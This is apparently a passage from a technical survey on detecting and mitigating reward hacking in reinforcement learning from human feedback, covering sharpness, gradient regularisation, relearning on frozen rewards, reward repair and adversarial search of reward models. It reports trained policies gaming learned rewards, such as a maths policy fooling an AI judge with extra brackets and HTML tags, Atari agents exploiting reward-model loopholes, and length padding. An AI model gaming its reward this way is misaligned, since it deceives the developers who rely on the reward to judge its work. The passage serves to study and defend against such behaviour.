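In the one-dimensional example, L = 2.5 is just large enough to allow the slopes of the genuine peak, and δ = 0.2 gives the same Lδ of 0.5. Suppose a policy draws its outputs from a normal distribution around 8 with standard deviation 0.1. On the narrow false peak, about 23% of its pairs are sharp, so the excess loss is at least 0.03. On the broad false peak, outputs within 0.2 of each other never differ by more than about 0.4 in learned reward, so none of the pairs are sharp and the formula gives a minimum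 excess loss of zero.

Even the narrow false peak produces few sharp pairs if the policy becomes less random. With a standard deviation of 0.02, only about one pair in a million is sharp, although the average learned reward is higher than before. This is one reason the full argument assumes a fixed amount of randomness. Language model training doesn't hold randomness fixed, and it can make the model's outputs much less varied.

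A more basic limitation is that the Bradley–Terry loss in this argument compares the policy's outputs only with one another. A policy is an artefact because a better policy exists elsewhere, and the loss cannot detect this if all the policy's outputs are overrated together. For the policy around the broad false peak, the excess loss is less than 0.0001. All of its outputs are worthless and their learned rewards are nearly equal, so the reward model correctly predicts that annotators would be almost indifferent between them. The reward model fails only when an output near 8 is compared with one near 3, where it predicts that annotators will choose the output near 8 with probability 0.73, although the true probability is 0.02.

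### From a flat optimum to few sharp pairs

Connecting sharp pairs to curvature takes another result. Ackermann and colleagues start from Lee and Yoon's argument that a flat peak in the policy's parameters makes its actions robust. They then assume that the learned reward is smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most b per unit of distance. Suppose that shifting all the policy's actions by up to D lowers the average learned reward by at most ℓ, and write Z for the random part of an action. The slope of the learned reward at the policy's average action is then at most

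G = ℓ/D + bD/2 + b · E‖Z‖.

The first two terms follow because a steeper slope would make some shift reduce the reward by more than ℓ. The third allows for the difference between the reward at one action and the reward averaged over the policy's randomness. Moving away from the average action can steepen the slope by at most b per unit of distance, so no sharp pair exists within a distance r = (K/δ − G)/b of it. At least one answer in any sharp pair must lie farther away than r, so the probability of a sharp pair is at most 2 · P(‖Z‖ > r).

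For the policy around the broad false peak, b is 2.2, and D = 0.3 gives G = 0.84 and r = 4.1. That is 41 standard deviations away, so the result guarantees that there are practically no sharp pairs. This is correct, but it does not show whether 8 is better than 3. On the narrow false peak, b is 500 and G exceeds K/δ, so the result gives no guarantee.

One result limits how many sharp pairs a flat policy can produce, and the other sets a minimum loss for a given number of sharp pairs. Together, they do not prove that flat optima have accurate rewards. Fewer sharp pairs lower the minimum loss, but the actual loss can stay high for other reasons. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they address only the loss caused by overly sharp peaks and have not shown whether their method avoids flat but incorrect regions.

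Their proof assumes normally distributed actions, as Lee and Yoon do, and the appendix adds the requirement that small parameter changes can shift the average action in every direction. This requirement removes one gap in Lee and Yoon's argument, but the stated radius still uses the direction in which the parameters have the largest effect.

For language models, the hardest assumption to satisfy is that the true reward is Lipschitz under some distance. Under the distance between meanings that Ackermann and colleagues suggest, a wrong answer and the same answer with odd formatting would be close, so a large difference in their scores would expose the reward model's error. But "the total is 12" and "the total is 13" may also be close, although only one is correct. Ackermann and colleagues concede that in mathematical reasoning only one exact answer may deserve any reward, which would violate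 continuity.

A developer needs to know which differences matter to people to choose a distance measure that separates the answer 12 from the answer 13 but not plain formatting from decorated formatting. Without that knowledge, the developer cannot tell whether a sharp peak is a reward-model error or a correct answer that small changes would spoil.

### What a gradient penalty changes

Ackermann and colleagues turn the argument into a training method, gradient regularisation, which maximises

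J_r(π) − γ · ‖∇J_r(π)‖².

The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it is zero at the top of every peak, sharp or flat. It acts on the slopes around the peak. For example, with γ = 0.01 and a policy that always outputs its only parameter, x, the narrow false peak at x = 8 still scores 5. At x = 7.9, the learned reward is 3.0 and its slope is 30, so the penalty is 9.2 and the regularised objective is about −6. An optimiser approaching from the left would have to cross this dip to reach the top. The penalty never exceeds 0.06 around the genuine peak or 0.04 around the broad false peak, so neither has a noticeable dip.

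Gradient regularisation can therefore keep training away from a narrow false peak, but it wouldn't move a policy that is already at the top. It also doesn't stop a search that jumps between distant outputs, as best-of-n does, and it has almost no effect on the broad false peak. The method can prevent some artefacts, but it doesn't provide a test for a finished policy. The experiments provide different evidence for prevention and for testing.

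### The gradient norm as a warning sign

To test whether the gradient norm tracks errors in the reward, Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They used GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt. An 8-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold labels. They also used reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy.

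At each checkpoint, they measured sharpness as the largest drop in average learned reward across 32 random perturbations of the weights. They also sampled summaries from the policy, labelled pairs of them with the gold model, and calculated the learned reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on those pairs. After each reset, the gradient norm spiked while the learned reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, sharpness and loss all fell.

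This pattern fits the hypothesis, but it would also appear if all three quantities depended on how far the run had converged. The gradient norm measures unfinished training whether or not the reward contains errors. The sharpness measure partly overlaps with the gradient norm, because moving the weights downhill lowers the objective even if it has no curvature. If each weight changes by independent normal noise with standard deviation s, the largest of 32 such drops in an objective without curvature averages about 2.1 times s times the gradient norm. Comparing sharpness between policies with equally small gradients would remove this overlap.

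A stronger result comes from an experiment that varied the strength of gradient regularisation for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same task. Stronger regularisation lowered the reward model's loss on 4,096 pairs with gold labels. With strong regularisation, the loss fell below its value before training, which did not happen with a KL penalty or with resets. Changing the regularisation changed the reward model's accuracy, so a shared trend over time cannot explain the result. But the pairs came from the policy's own answers, and the loss on them does not measure whether the reward model has come to overrate the policy's summaries as a group.

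The clearest warning sign was a rise in the gradient norm as reward hacking began, in an experiment with a language model as judge. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was given the problem, the correct answer, and the policy's reasoning and answer, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. Without regularisation, the judge's score rose quickly, while accuracy on test problems peaked early and then collapsed. The policy had learned to add excessive brackets and new HTML tags.

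A developer watching that run could have used the increase in gradient norm as a reason to inspect some answers. It is weaker as a test, because Ackermann and colleagues give no threshold or false-alarm rate. In their summarisation run, the norm had large spikes after every reset, even though training was productive. The norm can also stay low while a policy is bad, as it does when all the answers to a prompt score the same.

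### Gradient regularisation as a remedy

The evidence that gradient regularisation improves policies is much stronger. On GSM8K, Ackermann and colleagues compared training on the judge's scores with training on a rule that checked the final answer. Both rewards also included points for correct formatting. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Training | Rule, 0.5B policy | Judge, 0.5B policy | Rule, 1.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy |
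|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Training the larger policy on the judge without regularisation nearly destroyed its ability to solve the problems. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage, and gradient regularisation did better. For the 0.5B policy, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty by an average of 17 points over three random seeds, which is large compared with the standard deviations of about 2 to 3 points.

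Gradient regularisation raised the smaller policy's accuracy by 4 points when the rule checked the answers and by 20 points when the judge did. The method therefore helps most where the policy can exploit the reward, as the hypothesis predicts. But it also helps when the check is reliable, so some of the improvement may come from more stable optimisation. On MATH, a harder set of problems, it raised accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6% with a rule-based reward. Without regularisation, accuracy on the hardest problems declined after the first 250 steps while accuracy on the easiest ones kept improving. Ackermann and colleagues describe this as a form of reward hacking, but a policy can neglect hard problems even if the reward never overrates an answer.

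The larger policy still finished 8 points less accurate with the judge than with the rule. "Mitigates", the word in the full paper's title, describes that result better than "Prevents", the word in the conference abstract's title, *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Gradient regularisation also worked with reward models trained on preferences. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, a 3B policy trained with it won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers, against 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% without regularisation. GPT-4.1-Nano supplied both the preference labels and the final verdicts, so the experiment can reveal errors the reward model made in imitating GPT-4.1-Nano, but not biases in GPT-4.1-Nano's own preferences. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the procedure three times for a 1.5B policy. Gradient regularisation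 beat the KL penalty every time, but reference resets did slightly better when the reward model was most accurate.

Reference resets also show that the path of training matters. If every stage converges exactly, k stages with penalty τ end at the same policy as one stage with penalty τ/k. In the earlier example with vague, correct and flattering responses, the optimum at τ = 2 has a true reward of 0.38. Resetting the reference there and training to the new optimum gives the τ = 1 policy, which has a true reward of −0.01. Resets would therefore do harm if each stage converged completely.

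Ackermann and colleagues found that resets raised the win rate of Pythia 1B on TL;DR from 62.2% to 78.1%, but made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was already at 82.5%. They also compared a run with resets to a run with a correspondingly weaker penalty and no resets. After 1,200 steps the learned rewards were similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. The two runs should have had the same optimum, so the difference must come from the route training took or from how far it had converged. They attribute it to resets steering training towards flatter regions.

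One check by Ackermann and colleagues makes this explanation less certain. When they perturb the weights to estimate the penalty's effect, they reuse answers from the unperturbed policy. Sampling new answers would follow the mathematics more faithfully, but on TL;DR the best win rate was 53.0% with new answers and 58.4% with reused ones. They attribute the difference to the extra noise from resampling, though each figure comes from a single seed. It is still unclear how much of the benefit comes from flatness and how much from other effects of reusing answers.

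### Evidence from image models

For images, the choice of distance is easier to defend, because nobody can see a sufficiently small change in the pixels. If an invisible change causes a large drop in the learned reward, at least one of the two scores must be wrong. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image cause a classifier to mislabel it. They define sharpness as the average of

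r(x) − min r(x + ε), over all changes ε of length less than ρ,

where x is an image from the model. Their best results came from ρ = 0.01. Spread evenly over the 786,432 colour values in a 512 × 512 image, a change of that length alters each value by about 0.00001.

Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, against a learned reward called HPSv2. During training they recorded sharpness and two other scores, PickScore and ImageReward. Sharpness correlated at −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward, so images from sharper regions tended to score worse on both.

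PickScore and ImageReward are reward models, used in place of human raters because people could not rate every image. The correlations therefore show that greater sharpness goes with lower scores from other reward models, and they would not reveal an error that all three models share. They also come from one fine-tuning setup. If sharpness rises and quality falls during training, the two will correlate even if neither affects the other. Comparing many separate runs at the same learned reward would be a better test of whether sharpness identifies artefacts. Kim and Sim say they kept the one-step approximation of sharpness because it correlated best with generalisation, so the reported correlations may be somewhat higher than a new experiment would find.

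A good image can also have a sharply peaked score. Fine-tuning might add an invisible pattern that raises the score of a picture people already like. The reward model would then overrate the image, but that alone would not make the policy worse than an alternative. Sharpness under invisible changes is therefore better evidence of an inflated score than of an artefact.

Kim and Sim's remedy is to train on the flattened reward described earlier. They added it to several existing methods, including DRaFT and ReFL, which pass the reward's gradient back into the image generator. The results are for DrawBench, a set of test prompts.

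| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
| DRaFT | 25.59 | 20.96 | −0.062 |
| DRaFT with flattening | 26.67 | 21.12 | 0.035 |
| ReFL | 31.08 | 21.57 | 0.536 |
| ReFL with flattening | 31.67 | 21.70 | 0.671 |

DRaFT shows a slight sign of hacking, since PickScore declined while the training reward improved. Flattening reversed the decline. But ReFL raised all three scores without flattening, and flattening raised them further. Flattening also increased HPSv2.1, which was already the training objective. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from better optimisation, as in the gradient regularisation experiments.

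Staying close to the original model does not fully explain the benefit either. Flattening improved the scores with both ReFL and another method, DRTune, but the generated images ended closer to the original model's with ReFL and slightly further away with DRTune. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images, and describe this study as supporting evidence because it was too small for definitive conclusions.

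### Flat but wrong: the case of length

Ackermann and colleagues warn that if a learned reward has flat but incorrect maxima, gradient regularisation could cause reward hacking and the gradient norm could mislead developers. They did not observe this in their experiments and say they know of no reward with such maxima. The legal-reasoning model described earlier is a plausible candidate, because its mostly wrong answers received close to the highest possible score, which would leave little gradient.

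Length bias, the shortcut that Gao and colleagues suggested, is a more familiar candidate. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 for each token, useful or not. An answer with 300 tokens of padding gains 3 points, but deleting one token lowers the score by only 0.01, so the error rises gradually with length across the policy's outputs. A sharp pair with K = 2 would need two answers that differ in length by more than 200 tokens, and few sensible distance measures would treat them as close.

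The reward's gradient with respect to the policy's parameters changes during training. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 for each token, a policy stops after each token with a fixed probability, subject to a limit of 106 tokens, and training adjusts only the logit of that probability. The size of the gradient is 0.09 when answers average 10 tokens, rises to 0.31 at 53 tokens, and falls to 0.05 at 101 tokens, approaching zero as the policy nears the limit. A developer would see a rising gradient during the exploit and a flat optimum at the end. The figures would be the same if each extra token really did add 0.01 to the answer's value, so a developer cannot use the gradient norm to tell useful detail from padding.

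A gradient penalty might slow this growth in length, since the gradient increases before it falls, but it would slow useful growth equally. Once the policy reaches the limit, the penalty has practically no effect.

The preference-based experiments by Ackermann and colleagues were poorly suited to finding such an error, because they limited the policy's outputs to 106 tokens. With a bonus of 0.01 per token, length alone could change an answer's score by at most 1.05 points. Longer limits would let the bias change scores more, and measuring sharpness in policies that exploit it would test the hypothesis where it is most likely to fail.

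A developer who suspects length bias can check for it more directly by adding empty sentences to good answers and scoring them again. If the scores rise, the reward model is rewarding padding. This check works whether the peak is sharp or flat because it uses information the learned reward does not contain: the developer already knows that the added sentences are worthless.

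## Multi-start searches and retraining from scratch

A sharpness test examines only a policy and its near neighbours, so it cannot reveal a better policy elsewhere. A developer can search more widely by using multi-start search, which means training again from different starting points and comparing where the runs end. This is a standard method in numerical optimisation for functions with many peaks. In relearning, a variant for learned rewards, the developer freezes the reward and trains a new, randomly initialised policy on it. Neither method uses any outside information until someone judges the policies it produces.

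### How many starts are enough

Rinnooy Kan and Timmer, in *Stochastic Global Optimization Methods Part I*, describe the basic method in three steps.

1. Draw a starting point uniformly at random.
2. Run a local search from it until the search reaches an optimum.
3. Apply a stopping rule, and either return to step 1 or keep the best optimum found so far.

The starting points that lead to a given optimum form its basin. If the basin contains a share p of all starting points, each run has a probability p of ending there, and N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.05, it takes 59 runs to have at least a 95% chance of finding the basin. When p is small, the required number is roughly 3/p, so a basin that contains one starting point in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs to find.

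Developers rarely know p, or even how many optima exist. Boender and Rinnooy Kan, in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, estimate the number from the search itself. They assume that, before the search, every number of optima is equally likely and that, for a given number, every way of dividing the starting points among the basins is equally likely. If N runs have found w different optima, the expected total is then

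w(N − 1)/(N − w − 2).

For example, if 50 runs find 5 optima, the estimate is 5 × 49/43, or about 5.7. The same assumptions give a 54% probability that the search has already found every optimum. After N runs have found w optima, the chance that the next run will find a new one is w(w + 1)/(N(N − 1)), which is 1.2% here. One of their stopping rules ends the search when the estimated total rounds to the number already found. If that number is five, the search stops after 68 runs.

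The estimate depends only on N and w, so it would be 5.7 whether the search had found each of the five optima ten times, or one of them 46 times and the other four once each. Many people would take the second pattern as a sign that other rare optima remain undiscovered. A developer who expects a few large basins and many tiny ones should therefore treat the estimate as too low.

Training a policy takes far more compute than a typical local search, so developers can rarely do 59 runs. The table shows that a few runs establish little, even if they all end at the same optimum.

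| Runs, all ending alike | Chance of having hit a 5% basin | Largest share of starts that could lead elsewhere, at 95% confidence | Estimated number of optima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 45% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 40% | 26% | 1.3 |
| 20 | 64% | 14% | 1.1 |
| 59 | 95% | 5% | 1.0 |

To use the estimate, a developer has to decide when two policies count as the same optimum. Two large networks almost never end with identical weights, so requiring identical weights would make nearly every run a separate optimum. If every run is separate, w equals N and the formula does not apply, because it requires N to be greater than w + 2. Grouping the runs by behaviour avoids this, but broader groups give a lower estimate.

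The statistics also require independent starts, but runs of a language model usually share their pretrained weights. Runs that share weights differ only in random choices such as the order of the prompts and the answers sampled during training. In an extreme case, 5% of pretrained models might lead every run to a particular exploit, while the other 95% never do. Then 59 runs from 59 different pretrained models would have a 95% chance of finding the exploit, but 59 runs from a single pretrained model would have only a 5% chance, and adding more seeds would not raise it.

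### Keeping the best run

In numerical optimisation, the developer keeps the run with the best score. This is sensible when the score is correct, but with a learned reward it can select a reward-model artefact.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose each run starts at a random output between 0 and 10 and always moves uphill on the learned reward, however slight the slope. With the narrow false peak, runs starting below about 7.5 end at the genuine peak at 3, where the learned reward is 4. The other 25% end at the false peak at 8, where the learned reward is 5. A developer who does ten runs and keeps the one with the highest learned reward will get the artefact if any run reaches it, which happens 94% of the time.

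| False peak | Single run ends at the artefact | Best of ten runs is the artefact | Average true reward, single run | Average true reward, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 25% | 94% | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Broad | 49% | 99.9% | 2.0 | Less than 0.01 |

Local search also removes most of the protection that a narrow peak offered against random sampling. An uphill search can reach the top of the peak from any start above 7.5, so its effective width is about 2.5 instead of 0.13.

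Keeping the most common end point isn't a reliable alternative. It would usually work for the narrow peak but would be little better than a coin toss for the broad one. Basin sizes also depend on where the developer lets runs start. If outputs could range from 0 to 20, with the same reward formulas, 63% of runs would end at the narrow false peak.

Multi-start search is more useful for finding policies to compare than for choosing between them. With the narrow false peak, ten runs have a 94% chance of including both end points. A developer who keeps both policies, rather than only the highest-scoring one, can ask a few annotators to compare an output of 3 with an output of 8, which could reveal that the higher score is an artefact.

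### What agreement and disagreement imply

Runs may agree because they have all found the same strong exploit. They all optimise the same learned reward, so an error that attracts one run can attract the rest. Under a KL penalty, agreement is even less informative, because every run that fully converges must end at the same policy. In the earlier example with vague, correct and flattering responses, every converged run at τ = 0.5 favours the flattering one.

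If two policies behave differently but earn the same learned reward, that reward does not rank one above the other. Suppose one gives short, direct advice and the other gives long advice with many headings. If people strictly prefer the short advice, the learned reward is wrong about this choice. If the difference in true reward also exceeds the tolerance ε, the long-winded policy is an artefact. The pair is therefore a good choice for human labelling. If annotators prefer one policy's answers 70% of the time, about 50 comparisons will usually show that the two are not equally good.

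Some disagreements between runs are harmless. If two correct proofs of a theorem deserve the same score, it doesn't matter which one a model learns to write.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, explains why nearly tied behaviours can make training look erratic. The analysis covers tasks in which an agent earns a reward at each step and later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step. If the reward changes by at most δ everywhere, the value of each action under the best possible continuation changes by at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 when γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001. A reward change of this size might therefore reverse the order of two actions whose values differ by less than 0.2. An optimal policy would then switch completely from one to the other, even though the values change gradually with the reward.

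A jump like this is not evidence of an artefact. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons with different seeds will give slightly different scores, and policies trained on them may behave very differently wherever the best options are nearly tied. Xu also points out that developers can make use of this sensitivity. For instance, a small length penalty can settle a tie between a long answer and a short one without affecting choices where the difference in value is large.

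Xu proves that an entropy bonus removes the jumps, so the policy changes continuously with the reward. The bonus also makes the policy more random. Suppose two answers score 1.000 and 1.001. Without the bonus, the optimal policy always gives the second answer, and swapping the scores makes it always give the first. With a bonus of weight 0.1, it gives the second answer 50.2% of the time before the swap and 49.8% after.

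A KL penalty has the same effect. When answers have nearly equal reward, a converged run should therefore split its probability between them in roughly the same proportions as the reference policy does. If two runs with the same reward, reference policy and penalty each commit to a different answer, at least one of them has not reached the optimum of the penalised objective, so the developer should check convergence before collecting labels.

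### Training a new agent on a frozen reward

In reinforcement learning, developers often alternate between training the policy and updating the reward model on new comparisons of the policy's behaviour. The policy learns from a sequence of reward models, each of which only has to guide it from its current behaviour. Relearning tests whether the final reward model alone can train a policy from scratch.

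In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran an early version of this test. They trained agents on nine Atari games without giving the agents the score. The reward model learned from comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long, and in some experiments also from human demonstrations. In most experiments, a program that knew the true score made the comparisons. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons.

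They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, even though they had a finished reward model from the start. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these games, the learned reward rose sharply during training while the game score collapsed, because the new agents had found loopholes in the reward model.

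The Montezuma's Revenge result also shows the limits of checking a reward model on a good policy's behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues trained a reward model on labels from the program, and its reward tracked the true score well on the play of a successfully trained agent. But a new agent raised the frozen model's reward by playing in ways that lowered its true score.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. When they trained it alongside the agent, performance sometimes dropped temporarily while the learned reward rose, especially with noisy labels. But once the agent used an exploit often, the exploit also appeared in the clips sent for comparison, and the next update could correct it. This protection relies on annotators recognising the exploit. When people supplied the labels, they tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring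 in particular directions. Agents trained on the resulting rewards got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour, a problem that restarting on the same reward would not remove.

McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) focused on relearning in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They called the original policy the sampler and the new policy the relearner, because the original policy's behaviour supplies the clips for comparison. Their first experiments used HalfCheetah, the simulated running task described earlier. The true reward was forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. They trained each reward model on 2,000 comparisons, with synthetic labels that followed the Bradley–Terry formula.

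They varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, with total budgets from 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each budget they trained ten reward models, then five relearners on each, giving 50 relearning runs per budget.

A larger budget produced better samplers, but the relearners trained on the resulting reward models earned less true reward. A developer who judged the reward models by their samplers would therefore have chosen the ones that were worst for training new policies.

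McKinney and colleagues suggest that the comparisons came to cover too narrow a range of behaviour. In an example dataset from the largest budget, nearly all the clips showed good running, while an example dataset from the smallest budget included poor, middling and good behaviour. A reward model trained mostly on good running may distinguish fine differences between skilled policies but give an untrained policy little useful guidance. They inferred this from inspecting the data and did not test it by changing the mix of clips independently of the sampler's training.

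If the hypothesis is right, some of these failures may not be artefacts. A relearner can end with a low true reward because it found an exploit, as in the Atari games, or because the learned reward gave it too little guidance. McKinney and colleagues defined relearning failure by true reward alone, so their measure counts both cases. Comparing learned rewards would separate them. If the relearner's learned reward is at least as high as the sampler's but its policy is clearly worse, that policy is an artefact, and the sampler is the better policy that the definition requires. If the relearner's learned reward is lower, the run may have stalled.

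Their second experiment rules out poor optimisation as an explanation. The agent earned reward for staying in the inner half of a 20 × 20 grid, which was divided by a wall with a gap two cells wide. The grid was small enough to calculate the relearner's optimal policy directly, apart from a small, fixed amount of randomness, so no relearner could fail through insufficient training. Each reward model learned from 2,500 comparisons, and they repeated the experiment with 20 seeds.

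When the reward model was a single neural network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to zero. The samplers had spent most of their time in the inner half, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer half. Some networks scored some cells there higher than any cell in the inner half, and the optimal policies for those networks went to those cells.

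McKinney and colleagues then averaged the rewards of five networks trained on resampled versions of the data. Every relearner now did at least as well as its sampler, while the samplers' own performance hardly changed. Averaging helped because the networks made different errors in the outer half. If five errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation about 2.2 times smaller than that of a single error, so a false peak is less likely to exceed the genuine one. Averaging does not reduce errors that all five networks share. (Developers can also use the networks' disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, as the next section explains.)

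In a simpler 10 × 10 grid, where the agent only had to reach a corner, longer sampler training did not noticeably harm the relearners, which did slightly better than their samplers. The measured distance between the learned and true rewards still grew after about 400,000 steps, so a reward model can become less accurate overall and still produce good policies. McKinney and colleagues caution that their environments were simple and that shorter sampler training and ensembles may not help in larger ones.

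Relearning thus tests the reward model more directly than it tests the original policy. In HalfCheetah, the best samplers were paired with the rewards that failed most badly, so a relearning failure does not show that the original policy is an artefact. McKinney and colleagues note that someone who needs only a policy for the training environment could keep the sampler and discard the reward. A relearning failure matters when a developer wants to reuse the reward with a stronger algorithm, a different network or a longer training run.

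The researchers could identify failures in these experiments because they knew the true reward. If a relearner reaches a higher learned reward than the original policy, a developer who doesn't know the true reward needs judgements of both policies to tell whether the relearner has found an exploit or a better solution.

### Retraining after a repair

A developer who finds an exploit can correct the reward and train again. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* automates this process with a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which learns a correction to add to a human-written reward. In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current reward, collects comparisons between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, and updates the correction. Extra terms in the training loss discourage changes where the original reward already agrees with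 the comparisons. Where it disagrees, they favour lowering the reward of the rejected behaviour over raising that of the preferred one.

Agreement between successive policies is stronger evidence here than agreement between restarts, because new labels arrive between rounds. *Repairing Reward Functions* proves that if the optimal policy does not change from one round to the next, that policy's true reward is at least as high as the reference policy's.

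1. The labels compare every trajectory of the unchanged policy with every trajectory of the reference policy, and the repaired reward agrees with all of them.
2. The policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so under that reward none of its trajectories is worse than any trajectory of the reference policy.
3. Since the labels reflect the true reward, the same ordering holds for the true reward, and therefore for the averages.

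This argument assumes exact optimisation, error-free labels, and annotators who compare trajectories by how much value each action gave up relative to the best available action. In the experiments, the labels were noisy and followed the total reward of each trajectory instead. The guarantee is also only that the policy is no worse than the reference policy, so the policy could still be an artefact.

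The study tested the repaired rewards by training new policies with new random seeds, citing the failures that McKinney and colleagues had found. It used three seeds in each of three simulators, which modelled traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin treatment. The new policies were close to optimal in all three when trained for as many steps as the policies used during the repair.

With longer training, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. The original insulin reward had favoured cheap treatment over the patient's health, and the repaired reward had trained good policies from several seeds before performance declined. Running more seeds without training for longer would not have revealed the problem.

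*Repairing Reward Functions* recommends training a new policy for about as many steps as the policies used during the repair. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means the reward's reliability depends on the amount of optimisation, and a stronger algorithm might reach the reward's errors in fewer steps. Developers who reuse a reward therefore need to test it with at least as much optimisation as they intend to apply, and to judge the resulting policies by something other than the reward.

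### Searching for falsely high scores

Random restarts are an inefficient way to find rare errors. If a policy produces an overrated answer with probability one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A directed search can use the reward model's scores to look for such answers, much as an adversary would, but the developer may find it hard to recognize that an answer it finds deserves a low score.

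Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, address this by starting from a policy that tends to write bad answers. Their method, REFORM, reverses every label in a dataset of human comparisons and trains a language model on the result, so the model learns to write the kind of answer that annotators rejected. REFORM then steers the model, one token at a time, towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

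1. Take the five tokens that the misaligned model considers most probable next.
2. Add each one to the answer so far and score the partial answer with the reward model.
3. Choose the token with the highest value of r + α log π, where r is that score and π is the token's probability under the misaligned model. The weight α keeps the text readable.
4. Repeat until the answer is complete.
5. Keep the answer if it scores higher than the answer that annotators preferred for the same prompt.

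The search evaluates the reward model only 500 times for a 100-token answer. However, it uses the model to score unfinished text, which reward models are not normally trained to do. Pathmanathan and Huang accept this as a practical approximation.

They also run the search in the opposite direction, steering a model trained on the original labels towards low scores. One prompt asked how to launch a cyberattack on a bank. The dataset's preferred and rejected answers both discussed methods of attack, and scored 3.28 and 2.08. The search produced a refusal with erratic capital letters, which scored −1.21.

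To repair the reward model, Pathmanathan and Huang searched for variants of the 5% of training pairs that the reward model predicted most confidently, because earlier work had found that such pairs strongly influence training. They added the failures to the dataset and trained a new reward model from scratch. For the Anthropic Helpful–Harmless dataset, this increased the number of pairs from 42,537 to 46,790. The experiments used reward models based on Mistral 7B.

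| Dataset | Test pairs ranked correctly, original | Test pairs ranked correctly, REFORM |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful–Harmless | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| PKU BeaverTails | 68.8% | 67.0% |

Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell slightly, but the new reward models were on average less affected by padding, repetition and misspelling, though no less affected by changes in capitalisation. Retraining from scratch mattered, because when the researchers instead fine-tuned the existing BeaverTails reward model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy fell to between 51% and 52%, barely better than chance.

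The evidence is weakest for falsely high scores, which are the errors that create artefacts. REFORM found good answers with falsely low scores more effectively than two simpler methods, which altered answers at random or prompted a language model to change particular attributes. It was only about as good as those methods at finding bad answers with falsely high scores. It found more of these when it considered ten or more tokens at each step, but the text became less readable. Robustness was also measured by altering only the preferred answer in each pair, so that measure covered only falsely low scores.

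Gaps in the original comparisons also limit the search. A model trained on reversed labels writes answers that resemble the rejected ones, but its training provides no evidence that an unfamiliar kind of answer is bad. In the one-dimensional example, if all comparisons involve outputs from 0 to 7, reversing them provides no evidence about an output of 8. Pathmanathan and Huang used GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 to check that the variants still belonged to the intended class, which adds outside information but depends on those models' judgement. They also acknowledge that finding every failure may be intractable, so a search that finds none does not show that the reward model has none.

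Conversely, an error that a directed search finds may never affect a trained policy. The policy might give the overrated answer such a low probability that the policy never samples it during training, particularly under a KL penalty. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore also tested the repaired BeaverTails reward with best-of-16 selection, PPO and DPO. Gemini rated the resulting answers slightly less harmful than those produced with the original reward, while readability stayed similar. The PPO runs used early stopping, so they do not show whether longer training would reveal errors that the search missed.

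## Disagreement between reward models and distance from their training data

Multi-start searches retrain the policy and keep the reward model fixed. A developer can also train several reward models on the same comparisons and check whether they agree about the policy's outputs. If they disagree widely, at least one is wrong. This test assumes that independently trained reward models make different errors. A related test measures how far the policy's outputs are from the reward model's training data, and assumes that reward models make their serious errors where those data are thin.

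The two-worlds argument applies to both tests, because reward models that disagree about an output of 8 disagree whether or not people value that output. The tests are useful only if their assumptions hold for real reward models, which experiments can check.

### Building and reading an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used five models trained on identical data and differing only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the comparisons. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also varied the pretraining. They pretrained five copies of T5, an open language model, at each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each copy five times. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size, so they could compare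 ensembles whose members share a pretrained model with ensembles whose members do not.

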